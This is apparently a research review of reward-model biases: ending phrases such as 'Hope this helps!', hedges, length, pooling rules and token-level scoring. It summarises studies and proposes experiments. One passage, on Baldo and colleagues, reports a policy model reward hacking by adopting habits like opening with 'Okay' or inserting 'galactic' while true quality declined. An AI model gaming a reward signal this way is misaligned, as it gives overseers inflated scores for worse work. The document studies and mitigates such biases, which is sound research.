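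According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the ideal score for an unfinished response that the language model will complete once is the average value of its possible continuations. Suppose a response begins with the wrong meeting time, and the language model would go on to correct it 30% of the time. If a corrected response is worth 1 and an uncorrected one 0, the ideal partial score is 0.3, even for a response that would have included the correction. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, train a model to score unfinished reasoning by a related measure, how much it raises smaller language models' success rate on the problem. Selecting by even an ideal partial score would sometimes discard the response that would have turned out best, and Cheshmi and colleagues expect this to happen more in tasks where quality emerges late, such as writing code that requires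 backtracking.

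## Whether closing phrases and confidence statements raise the score

Adding a sentence to a response tests the weight of endings more cleanly than cutting the response, because the longer text is still complete and has its own final token. In the best measurement of this kind, a leading reward model scored programming answers higher when they ended with "Hope this helps!", although an independent judge preferred neither version. But the same model also scored answers higher when they began with a stock opening sentence, and hardly anyone has tested the same sentence in different positions.

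### An automated search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Zhang, Huo and colleagues fooled with nonsense. They wrote down 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate prompts for each. Another language model then looked at sampled responses with their scores and proposed attributes that the high-scoring ones shared, so the search did not start from a list of suspected biases. A program tested these proposals, kept the most promising, and asked for variations on them over five rounds.

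To test an attribute A, a language model rewrites a response so that it has the attribute, changing as little else as possible. The reward model's preference, R(A), is the average of

r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)

over many prompts x and responses y. A second number, J(A), is the share of pairs in which a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. Wang and colleagues call the attribute a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. In other words, the reward model has to favour it and the judge has to dislike it.

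A rewrite may change more than the intended attribute, so three models from different companies did the rewriting, and a result counted only if it held for at least two of them. When two rewriters added the same attribute to the same response, the changes in score correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53. The exact wording of an edit therefore seems to affect the score a lot.

Seventeen candidates from seven of the topics reached a final test on new prompts. Ten held up for both the reward model and the judge, including inventing a quotation from an official, claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and putting three spaces between words.

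### The result for "Hope this helps!"

Only one of the 17 candidates, closing a Python debugging answer with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!", requires text to come at the end. The phrase raised the score by 0.96, 0.93 or 0.88, depending on the rewriter. The judge's share was 50% each time, so the judge did not dislike the phrase, and that is the only reason it is not among the ten confirmed biases.

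By the earlier definition, a reward model can show ending bias even when the judge does not dislike the ending. The judge was evenly split between answers with and without the phrase, so the score should not have changed, and the whole average increase of 0.92 is excess. Taken at face value, an increase of that size implies that about 72% of people would prefer the answer with the phrase.

The placement test's formula, ln(s/(1 − s)), also gives the justified change for other attributes. The scores and the judge's shares in this table are averages over the three rewriters.

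| Attribute | Place | Change in score | Judge prefers it | Justified change | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hope this helps!" | End | +0.92 | 50% | 0 | +0.92 |
| A sentence promising objective analysis "As an AI" | Start | +1.27 | 39% | −0.45 | +1.72 |
| Unsourced quotation from an official | Anywhere | +1.21 | 13% | −1.87 | +3.08 |
| Advice to see a mental health professional | Anywhere | +2.82 | 21% | −1.30 | +4.12 |
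| Three spaces between words | Throughout | +1.16 | 2% | −3.89 | +5.05 |

The closing phrase has the smallest excess of the five, and the stock opening's is almost twice as large. This counts against the idea that the reward model overrates text mainly because it comes last, though the comparison is rough because the sentences and topics differ. Some of the "anywhere" edits may also come at the end of the reply. Wang and colleagues print three examples of the mental health advice. In two of them the advice is the last sentence of the reply, and in the third only a stock closing question follows it.

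The size of each excess also depends on how much a point means. This reward model's scores cover a wide range, with averages from below zero to above +30 in the nonsense experiment, so one point may mean less than the Bradley-Terry formula implies. If a point meant a third as much, the excess for "Hope this helps!" would shrink to about 0.3, while the excess for triple spacing would still be about 4.3.

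Neither the phrase's length nor its closing exclamation mark seems to explain much of its effect. The phrase is only three words long, and on a broad mixture of prompts this reward model scored responses with exclamation marks about one point lower. The model also scored responses about half a point lower when they opened with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure". A readout that favours endings might explain why a friendly closing raised the score when a friendly opening lowered it, but the phrases and prompts also differed.

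An effect can reverse from one topic to another. Triple spacing raised scores by 2.37 on average for conspiracy theories but lowered them by 2.20 for Python debugging and by 3.68 for workplace emails. "Hope this helps!" reached the final test only on Python debugging, so it might not raise the score of a medical answer or a poem.

The judge's indifference is also in some doubt. The phrase reached the final test because the judge had preferred answers without it in an earlier round. A share of exactly 50% with all three rewriters could mean that the judge called nearly every pair a tie. If the judge in fact slightly prefers answers without the phrase, the excess is a little larger than 0.92.

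### An earlier experiment with "Thank you. No problem!"

An informal 2024 experiment tested a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, by adding "Thank you. No problem!" before or after a short correct answer, that the capital of France is Paris. The phrase raised the score substantially, and "Thank you" alone raised it less.

The experimenters also used sparse autoencoders to find four features that responded to the phrase, including one for "No problem" after a thank-you and one for the punctuation that followed. Switching these features off lowered the score, but in most versions the response still scored higher than the plain answer, so something else in the added text also raised the score.

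The phrase raised the score whether it came before or after the answer, which suggests that the reward model rewarded the words themselves and not only their position. But the responses were only a sentence or two long, so even a phrase at the start was close to the final token.

The main objection is that the text was unlike anything in the training data. In HH-RLHF, the user says thank you and the assistant replies that it was no problem. The data probably had no single reply containing both the thanks and the response, so the model had no examples of how people would rate one. A high score for such a reply shows that the model handles unfamiliar text badly, but it may be weak evidence about ordinary closings. "Hope this helps!" is a better test in this respect because answers often end that way.

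### Doubt at the start and confidence at the end

Statements of confidence could also raise a score without improving the answer. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the Skywork model above, on answers that began with a hedge and, separately, on answers that ended with a confidence label.

The first test compares "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. Hedging the correct answer lowered the rate at which the models chose it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

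The models also usually scored wrong answers higher without a hedge. On grade-school math, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. The one clear exception was a Llama-based reward model from the research institute AllenAI, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions.

So a few words at the start of a response can change the ranking a great deal. But these responses were only one sentence long, and a hedge at the start of a long response might affect the final state much less.

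For the second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. The versions differ by only one word near the end, so the test isolates the ending well. They then calculated the rank correlation between the preferred label and whether the reward model had picked the correct answer from the options. The correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model, the highest of the five models, and 0.00 for the older DeBERTa model.

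A positive correlation means that a model tended to favour higher confidence on questions it could answer, which is desirable. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because the model might choose "high" almost every time or choose labels at random. The correlation also doesn't measure how many points "confidence: high" adds. The label always followed a correct answer, so high confidence was always appropriate. A test for ending bias would need to put the same labels on wrong answers and compare the changes in score.

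### Added length can help or hurt

A longer closing adds content and also makes the whole response longer. To measure the effect of length alone, Fein and colleagues used three solutions to each grade-school math problem: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a verbose correct one (477). If length had no effect, a reward model would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was concise or verbose.

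DeBERTa chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and the Skywork Llama model's from 75.2% to 67.7%. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for long answers.

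The direction of the length effect can also vary within one model. On the mixed tasks of RewardBench 2, the Skywork Llama model's scores still rose with length (rank correlation 0.27). Where a model penalizes length, the penalty could hide a bonus for a long closing.

### The order of options in the prompt

Fein and colleagues also varied the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, which changes the prompt, not the ending of the response. They give the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions as 2 to 28%, though their detailed results range from 0.8 points, for the Skywork Llama model on a test of academic knowledge, to 27.7 points, for DeBERTa on grade-school math.

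The four newer models favoured the first option over the last, while DeBERTa favoured the last. The newer models are causal, and the first option is furthest from the end of the text, so a general preference for nearby text would have produced the opposite result.

DeBERTa might be even stronger evidence against the readout view, because models of this type normally classify a text from the state of its first token. If this reward model does too, reading the last token cannot be why it prefers the last option.

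But Fein and colleagues do not state which token's state DeBERTa's own head uses to compute its score. Their correction, built from the state at the last non-padding token, changed DeBERTa's choices considerably, so it is unclear which state produced the scores. DeBERTa was also right only 26.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its preference for the last option is weak evidence about any readout.

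### Which tests vary the position

The placement test requires making the same edit in several places and getting an independent judgment of quality. None of these experiments does both for the text of a response.

| Edit | Place | Same text tried elsewhere | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hope this helps!" (Wang and colleagues) | End of response | No | AI judge |
| "As an AI" sentence (Wang and colleagues) | Start of response | No | AI judge |
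| "Thank you. No problem!" (2024 experiment) | Before or after the answer | Yes | None |
| Hedge (Fein and colleagues) | Start of response | No | Known answers |
| Confidence label (Fein and colleagues) | End of response | No | Known answers |
| Correct option (Fein and colleagues) | List in the prompt | Yes, in the prompt | Known answers |

Wang and colleagues' method could fill the gap with little extra work. It already measures the change in score and the judge's preference, so researchers would only need to define two more attributes, one for the same phrase as the first sentence and one for it in the middle. A neutral sentence, such as an offer to explain any step in more detail, would suit this test better than "Hope this helps!", which makes little sense at the start.

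### Removing a direction from the final state

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the biases by editing the final hidden state h. For hedging, they averaged h over many hedged answers, averaged it over the same answers without the hedge, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction p. The edited state is

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, the edit removes everything in h that lies along p. For a head that multiplies h by weights w, this is the same as changing the weights, because

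w·h′ = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

The right-hand side has the same form as BiasReducer's edit, so the two methods differ mainly in how they find the direction. The table shows results before and after the edit with α = 1. The length column gives accuracy with verbose correct solutions minus accuracy with concise ones, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to a hedge | Effect of length | Confidence correlation |
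|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | −11.8 → −3.0 | 0.07 → 0.15 |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | −13.9 → −3.1 | 0.18 → 0.39 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 | 0.27 → 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 | 0.35 → 0.13 |

The edit nearly eliminated the average score penalty for a hedge in the four newer models. On confidence labels, it helped the two Qwen models but made the two Llama models worse. The Llama models had the best correlations before the edit, so it probably removed useful information about confidence along with the bias. Removing only half of the direction raised the AllenAI model's correlation from 0.27 to 0.33 and left the Skywork Llama model's about the same.

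The edits had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before the edits and after the hedging edit, and 69.3% after the length edit. In a best-of-64 test on grade-school math, the length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

Fein and colleagues also tested how much of each property lies along a single direction. They trained a simple classifier to tell hedged answers from direct ones using only the final token's state, and measured the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen hedged answer above a randomly chosen direct one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the AllenAI model, removing one direction lowered this probability from 1.00 to 0.55, which hid most of the information about hedging from the classifier. The hedge came at the start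 of the answer, so the initial 1.00 shows that the final token's state retained information about the opening, at least in these short answers.

Researchers could apply the same method to endings. They could average the final states of responses with a stock sentence at the end, subtract the average for the same responses with the sentence at the start, and remove the resulting direction. If this removed a bonus for late placement with little loss of accuracy, developers could correct the bonus without changing the pooling.

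### What language models learn from the scores

A higher score for a closing phrase matters most if training makes the phrase more common. Wang and colleagues did not find "Hope this helps!" in the sample of original answers they checked, and they point out that a language model may never learn to exploit a preference for text it rarely writes.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked which habits do spread. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks: replying to a client as a counsellor, and writing short stories. Each task had its own Bradley-Terry reward model. Every five steps, another language model examined 32 responses with their scores and could write a penalty for an undesirable habit that the reward model seemed to favour. The training reward then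 became

r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalized habits in y)

with a third language model checking every response for the habits.

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality got worse. On a counselling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the trained model peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80.

The clearest growth was in habits outside the endings. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". Closings also became formulaic. Baldo and colleagues report replies that open with "Okay" and end with a question offering two options. In one, a client describes having ice cream with their wife, and the reply ends by asking whether they would rather talk about their family or something else.

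The penalties give a rough idea of how prominent endings were. The model that wrote them had been told to look for closings, because its instructions listed "formulaic openers and closers" as typical tricks. None of the 20 counselling penalties applies specifically to the end of a reply. One targets filler such as "Nice" at the start, and another targets menus of options wherever they occur. Among the 15 story penalties, one targets overlong sentimental epilogues. If the reward models had strongly overrated endings in general, there would probably be more penalties for endings.

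In all four comparisons that Baldo and colleagues print, the model trained with penalties also ends its reply with a question, so ending with a question was not in itself the problem. A counsellor has good reason to end this way, because the client speaks next.

They also tested whether better data would fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original training set of about 30,000. In each new pair, the rejected reply had at least one of the penalized habits and the preferred reply had none. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. Training a language model against it still lowered quality after an initial rise, and the language model developed mostly new habits. A developer who retrained a reward model to stop favouring closing questions might likewise find that another habit replaced them.

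### How training could exaggerate a weak preference

Reward models might overrate a closing phrase because of how they learn the exceptions to a rule. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different parts of the same dataset, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent for the other five. For each pair they calculated

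memorization = P(correct | pair in training) − P(correct | pair held out)

where P is the average probability that the models gave to the human's choice. A pair with 0.9 in training and 0.4 when held out has a memorization score of 0.5. They did this for PRISM and Community Alignment, using a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and checked that a 3-billion-parameter version gave similar scores on PRISM.

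They then tested which of 84 features of each response predicted memorization. The features included length, emotional tone, whether the response complied with the request, and 23 kinds of conversational act. The reward models handled unseen pairs well when the preferred response was longer or more complex, but had to memorize many of the pairs where it was not. They also generalized easily to responses that complied with a request and tended to memorize refusals. On new responses, the models applied the simple rule again.

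The features for conversational acts record whether an act occurs in a response but not where, so they can't distinguish a closing remark from the same remark at the start. But if reward models treat closing phrases as they treat length, the Bradley-Terry loss could make a weak preference much stronger.

Movva and colleagues associated a closing question in HH-RLHF with a win rate of about 54%. If a reward model could use no other information, training would give the question a bonus of 0.16. If the bonus rose higher, updates from the 46% of pairs where the response with the question lost would outweigh the others and lower it again. But if the model has memorized its training pairs well enough to score the preferred response two points higher in every pair, including that 46%, each pair has the same update weight, about 0.12. The 54% then raise the bonus more in total than the 46% lower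 it, so it keeps growing past 0.16.

This would happen with any pooling method, since the argument doesn't depend on which token positions the score is computed from. The argument would also apply to a stock opening such as "As an AI", which could be why the Skywork model overrates phrases at both ends of a response.

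## Pooling the whole response instead of its last token

Training could exaggerate a weak preference for closing phrases under any pooling rule, so researchers have to change the readout to find out how much it adds. Zang's method kept the last-token readout, since a model that has learned to imitate bidirectional attention still computes its score from hₙ. Several groups have compared the accuracy of other pooling rules, but none of them measured sensitivity to endings. Last-token pooling was usually slightly more accurate than averaging, and the one study that combined the two found that the combination was slightly more accurate than either alone.

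### The rules and their formulas

| Rule | Pooled vector |
|---|---|
| Last token | hₙ |
| Mean | h̄ = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n |
| Max | m, where entry m[j] is the largest of h₁[j], …, hₙ[j] |
| Attention | a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, with aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / (e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·hₙ)) |
| Last token joined to the mean | [hₙ; h̄], a vector twice as long |

In attention pooling, q is a learned vector called a query. States that point in the same direction as q get more weight, and the weights add up to 1. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a reward model for research questions, uses a learned query but applies it only to the last 50 tokens. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) gives every token a reward rₜ and a gate gₜ between 0 and 1. The final score is the weighted average

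R = (g₁r₁ + … + gₙrₙ) / (g₁ + … + gₙ)

A head on a joined vector has separate weights for each half, so r = u·hₙ + v·h̄ + b.

With mean pooling and a linear head, the response's score is the average of the scores that the head would give at each token:

w·h̄ + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)] / n

The Bradley-Terry loss then trains the state at every position directly, somewhat as losses on intermediate tokens do.

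### A five-token closing in a 200-token response

The example below is a response with a 195-token body and a five-token stock closing. The results are derived from the formulas, and nobody has measured them in a trained reward model.

Under causal attention, the closing can't change any of the 195 states before it. If the average leaves out the end-of-sequence token, adding the closing changes a mean-pooled score by exactly

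(5/200) × (c − d)

where c is the average token score over the closing and d is the average over the body. The closing's own states make up only 2.5% of the mean. "Hope this helps!" added 0.92 to the Skywork model's scores. To add as much here, the closing's tokens would have to score about 37 points higher than the body's. Training could make w larger and so spread the token scores further apart, but this would also magnify every difference within the body. Last-token pooling has no such limit, because hₙ is the whole pooled vector.

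Averaging also limits the effect of endings that should change the score a lot. If a five-token correction at the end of this response should raise the score by 2.9, as in the meeting example, its tokens would have to score almost 120 points above the rest. Averaging could therefore remove an ending bias but also make the score less sensitive to late corrections.

Averaging may also tilt the score toward the opening, as it did in the ten-token example from Chowdhury's calculation. The mean weights all 200 states equally, and earlier tokens can influence more of them. The first token can influence all 200, the second 199, and so on down to the last, which can influence only its own. Of the 20,100 pairs of a token and a state it can influence, the first five tokens account for 990 and the last five for 15. These counts show only what a token *can* influence, and a trained network might make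 little use of the opening.

*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) describes mean and max pooling as position-invariant and attributes any remaining bias to positional embeddings and training. This is right for the bidirectional encoders it studies, but in a causal model the attention mask is also a source of bias.

The 2.5% limit doesn't apply to the other rules. Under max pooling, a single token in the closing can set any entry of the pooled vector. Max pooling also gives the head an easy cue to length, because no entry can fall as the response gets longer. Learned weights can restore most of the emphasis on endings. If the gates are 0.9 on the five closing tokens and 0.05 on the other 195, the closing gets 32% of the weight. A reward model with learned pooling could learn this emphasis from its preference data.

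### The 2023 comparison

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 91,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They tried four readouts: the last token of the text, the end-of-sequence token after it, the average of all states, and the maximum. The last token was the most accurate throughout training, and max pooling was the worst. They show these results only as curves, but their standard last-token model finished at 73.0% accuracy on helpfulness pairs and 72.5% on harmlessness pairs.

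Moving the readout one position later, to the end-of-sequence token, clearly lowered accuracy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the token was absent from LLaMA's pretraining and that fewer than 200,000 pairs were not enough to train its hidden state. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about current chat models, which have usually been trained with a marker at the end of each turn.

The most accurate readout, which takes the score at the last word or punctuation mark, was also the most exposed to closings. At that position, the residual connections carry part of the closing directly to the score, instead of the end marker. A developer who chose between these two readouts by accuracy alone could get a reward model that is more sensitive to endings.

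The test also put averaging at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues averaged all the states, including those of the shared prompt, so only about a third of the average could help tell two typical HH-RLHF replies apart. Larger head weights would make up for this, but the models trained for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate. Averaging over the reply alone might have worked better.

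Cheng and colleagues also varied which side of overlong inputs they truncated. Truncating from the right gave the worst accuracy on HH-RLHF. This removes the end of the reply, but it also removes text that differs between the two replies and keeps text they share, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of endings.

### Two comparisons from 2026

*You Only Judge Once* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 73,000 preference samples and tested it on six benchmarks of responses about images and videos. Scoring from the last token was 0.2 points more accurate than scoring from the mean over the whole response, a difference too small to matter. By comparison, changing the activation function in the scoring head from SiLU to ReLU lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and changing it to tanh lowered it by 4.3.

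A better indication of the noise comes from the same experiments, where joining the state of a response's first token to that of its last lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, to 63.4%. The first token's state contains almost nothing about the response, and the head could have ignored it by setting the weights on it to zero. The drop suggests that noise in training alone can produce differences of that size.

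When the margin between the two rules is small, the better rule can also change from one task to another. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model four times with each rule. The mean had the better F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a task with five categories, at 0.864 against 0.853, but the last token did better on a task with 14 categories, at 0.866 against 0.851.

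The clearest and most recent comparison is *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3 models as ordinary scoring models on 95,017 preference pairs and then froze them. For each response, ProbeRM takes the state at the end-of-turn marker and the mean of the answer's states, from six layers each, and joins them into one vector. Five linear heads, trained on ratings from two AI models, use this vector to predict ratings from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. The score is the average of the five predictions.

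The table gives average accuracy in percent over four benchmarks.

| Input to the heads | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn state and mean, joined | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| End-of-turn state only | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| Mean only | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| Original scoring model from the first stage | 61.3 | 62.5 |

The end-of-turn state beat the mean by 1.4 points in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger. Joining the two added another 0.7 points in the smaller model and 0.4 in the larger. The new heads and ratings made a bigger difference than the pooling. Even with only the end-of-turn state, the new heads were 4 to 5 points more accurate than the original scoring models.

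The comparison probably favours the end-of-turn state. If the first stage read its score at the last token, as scoring models usually do, training had already prepared that state, but not the average, for judging responses. For a similar reason, switching embedding models that were already trained to last-token pooling lowered their scores by more than 20 points. A fair test would train the whole model separately for each pooling rule.

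Wang and colleagues also prove that joining can't reduce the information available. A head on the joined vector can reproduce any head that uses the end state alone by setting v to zero, so the best joined head must be at least as good as the best end-state head. But a trained head can fall short of the best possible one, as the first-token result in *You Only Judge Once* suggests.

The proof is also no guarantee of lower ending bias. When a closing changes, the linear part of the joined score changes by

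u·(change in hₙ) + v·(change in h̄)

The 2.5% limit applies only to the second term, so appending the mean would reduce ending sensitivity only if training moved enough weight from u to v. In ProbeRM, compared with the other four heads, the accuracy head relied more on one of the averages, and the compliance head relied more on one of the end-of-turn states. An early factual error counts as much as a late one, so it makes sense for an accuracy rating to draw on the whole answer.

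The last token may have a larger advantage in reasoning. *Silence the Judge* (2026) derives rewards from how the hidden states of sampled solutions cluster. For Qwen3 models of three sizes, accuracy was 2.5 to 2.9 points higher with the last token's state than with the mean over all tokens. Averaging only selected key tokens did worse than the plain mean. These results are consistent with endings deserving extra weight in reasoning, since a solution's last state comes after its final answer.

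### Why averaging changes so little

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared pooling rules in three language models that had no reward training. The task was to tell passages with a property, such as an academic tone or toxicity, from passages without it. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. Each score is the probability that a simple classifier ranks a random passage with the property above a random one without it, averaged over 17 properties. Guessing would score 0.5.

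| Pooling | Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 2, 9B | Mistral, 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Max | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The last token beat the mean in Llama but lost to it in the other two models, so the ranking of pooling rules in reward models may depend partly on the underlying model. Max pooling did poorly, as it did in the 2023 comparison. The best of the 19 rules averaged 0.780, only 0.016 above the last token, although Agarwal found gaps of 0.04 to 0.11 on properties of medium difficulty.

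Even in these untuned models, the last token's state did almost as well as the average of several hundred tokens' states. This weakens the argument that a single vector must lose much of a long response, at least for properties such as tone that run through the whole text. The result is weaker evidence about details that occur only once. On hedging, where the two versions of a passage differed in only a few words, every pooling rule scored near chance, so averaging didn't recover the missing information.

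Work on text that models write themselves may explain the small gain from joining. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions. They measured how closely the similarities between scenes in its pooled states matched those in a vision model, with 1 being a full match. The mean over 128 generated tokens scored 0.41, while the best single position scored 0.29. Mixtures of the early, middle and late parts did better than any one part, so the tokens seem to hold complementary information.

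A reward model, however, usually reads text that another model wrote. On prompt text, which Qwen3 also read but did not write, averaging was no better than using the best of the late tokens. When Qwen3 read descriptions by another model, OLMo 3, averaging over more tokens helped at first and then hurt, perhaps because the descriptions contained errors, such as placing a Dublin power station in Ontario. In the reverse pairing, OLMo 3's states agreed with the vision model better on Qwen3's text than on its own text. The benefit of averaging thus depends on both the reader and the text, and a large gain in reward models would be surprising.

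### An experiment that measures accuracy and ending sensitivity

Accuracy is a poor measure of sensitivity to endings. Two reward models can rank the same 68% of pairs correctly even if one adds a full point for a stock closing and the other adds nothing, as long as the closing decides the ranking in few of the pairs. One of ProbeRM's four benchmarks, RM-Bench, tests for format bias, but the pooling comparison reports only the average over all four, so it doesn't show whether mean pooling reduced even that bias.

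The closest experiment comes from document search. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) trained the encoder ModernBERT with four pooling rules, including the mean and the last token, on four sets of data that differed in where the relevant text appeared. With every rule, the model learned to favour the position its training data favoured, and evenly spread data gave a more balanced model. Pooling changed overall performance but had less effect on the direction of the bias than the data did. This is good evidence that position bias in search comes mainly from the training data. But ModernBERT has bidirectional attention, so its last token has no special access to the text and its first token doesn't feed into more states than the others. A causal reward model differs in both respects, so it could behave differently.

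The same design would work for reward models, using preference pairs that reward a stock sentence equally at the start and at the end. Researchers would train a causal model separately with each of four readouts: the last token of the text, the end-of-sequence token, the mean of the response's states, and the last state joined to that mean. Each readout would need several training runs because accuracy can easily change by a point from one run to the next.

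The placement test would then measure each model's excess for three edits: the stock sentence, a factual error, and a correction of an earlier mistake. Mean-pooled scores may have a narrower range, so the researchers would first have to use ordinary pairs to put all the models' scores on a common scale.

The results would show whether the readout is at fault and also whether averaging fixes the bias. If the mean-pooled models overrate the stock sentence at the start, averaging has only moved the bias. If the stock closing has no effect on their scores but the late correction has too little, averaging has only made the models less sensitive to endings in general.

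Varying the length of the response would be a further check. Five tokens make up 10% of a 50-token response and 1% of a 500-token one. If the token scores stay similar, a five-token closing should affect the longer response's mean-pooled score about a tenth as much. The arithmetic of last-token pooling would not produce this decline.

A first version could save computing by keeping the backbone frozen, as ProbeRM does, and fitting only new heads to different inputs. Wang and colleagues tested their heads on 200 responses that an AI model had edited to make one quality worse, such as clarity or accuracy. Making the same edits at the start and at the end would give a first measurement. It would miss any emphasis on endings that the backbone had learned in the first stage, because the frozen states would contain that emphasis however the new heads pooled them.

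## Training the score at every token or sentence

Some methods train the head's output at earlier tokens too, or divide the final score among the tokens or sentences of a response. These methods give developers better scores for unfinished responses and more detailed rewards for training. But several of them use the final score as their target or total, so an ending bias in that score carries over. None of the studies measured how much the ending affects the score.

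### Two extra loss terms

Standard reward models perform near chance when they score a response at its midpoint. To improve on this, Nikulkov developed temporally coherent reward modeling, which trains the reward head's output at every token to predict the final score. The method needs no new labels or changes to the architecture.

Write rₖ for the head's output at token k and rₙ for the final score. The method adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

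lookahead = (r₁ − rₙ)² + (r₂ − rₙ)² + … + (rₙ₋₁ − rₙ)²

smoothness = (r₁ − r₂)² + (r₂ − r₃)² + … + (rₙ₋₁ − rₙ)²

The first has a weight of 0.01 and the second 0.1, and both apply to the preferred and the rejected response. In each bracket, training treats the second number as a fixed target and adjusts only the first.

The lookahead term is smallest when each output equals the expected final score. Suppose many training responses begin with the same words. Under causal attention, the hidden state after those words is the same in all of them, so the head has to give one output, f, for the whole group. If a quarter of the group ends with a score of 4 and the rest with 0, the average squared error is

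¼(4 − f)² + ¾f²

This is smallest at f = 1, the group's average final score.

The smoothness term leads to the same result one token at a time. At the second-to-last token, the best output is the average final score. One token earlier, it is the average of those averages, which is again the average final score, and so on back to the start. The argument depends on the targets being fixed, because if training moved both numbers in each bracket, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

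A trained network only approximates this. When Nikulkov compared partial scores with final ones, high partial scores tended to rise further and low ones to fall further, so the partial scores had reacted too weakly to the text so far. The error also did not shrink to zero just before the end, because the score often jumped at the end-of-sequence token. Nikulkov considers the jump reasonable because, until that token appears, the response could still add a mistake or correct one.

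### Results at the midpoint and at the end

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, using the first half of each response or the whole of it.

| Base model | Standard, half | Coherent, half | Standard, whole | Coherent, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 48.0 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 52.3 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.4 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
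| Qwen3, 8B | 52.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 60.1 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |

Midpoint accuracy rose by 5 to 34 points, while accuracy on whole responses changed by at most 0.6 points. The largest models ranked almost 89% of pairs correctly from the first half alone, which fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that preference signals appear early. But the gain depends on the data. On HH-RLHF, the Llama model's midpoint accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 66.1%, compared with 72.5% for whole responses.

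ImplicitPRM, an older method, needs no last-token score. It trains a language model with DPO and scores each token by how much more likely the trained model makes it than the original model did. The response's score is the sum of its token scores. ImplicitPRM beat Nikulkov's method at the midpoint for the 0.6-, 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, but its accuracy on whole responses was 6 to 11 points below that of the standard models, which score a response from a single state at the end.

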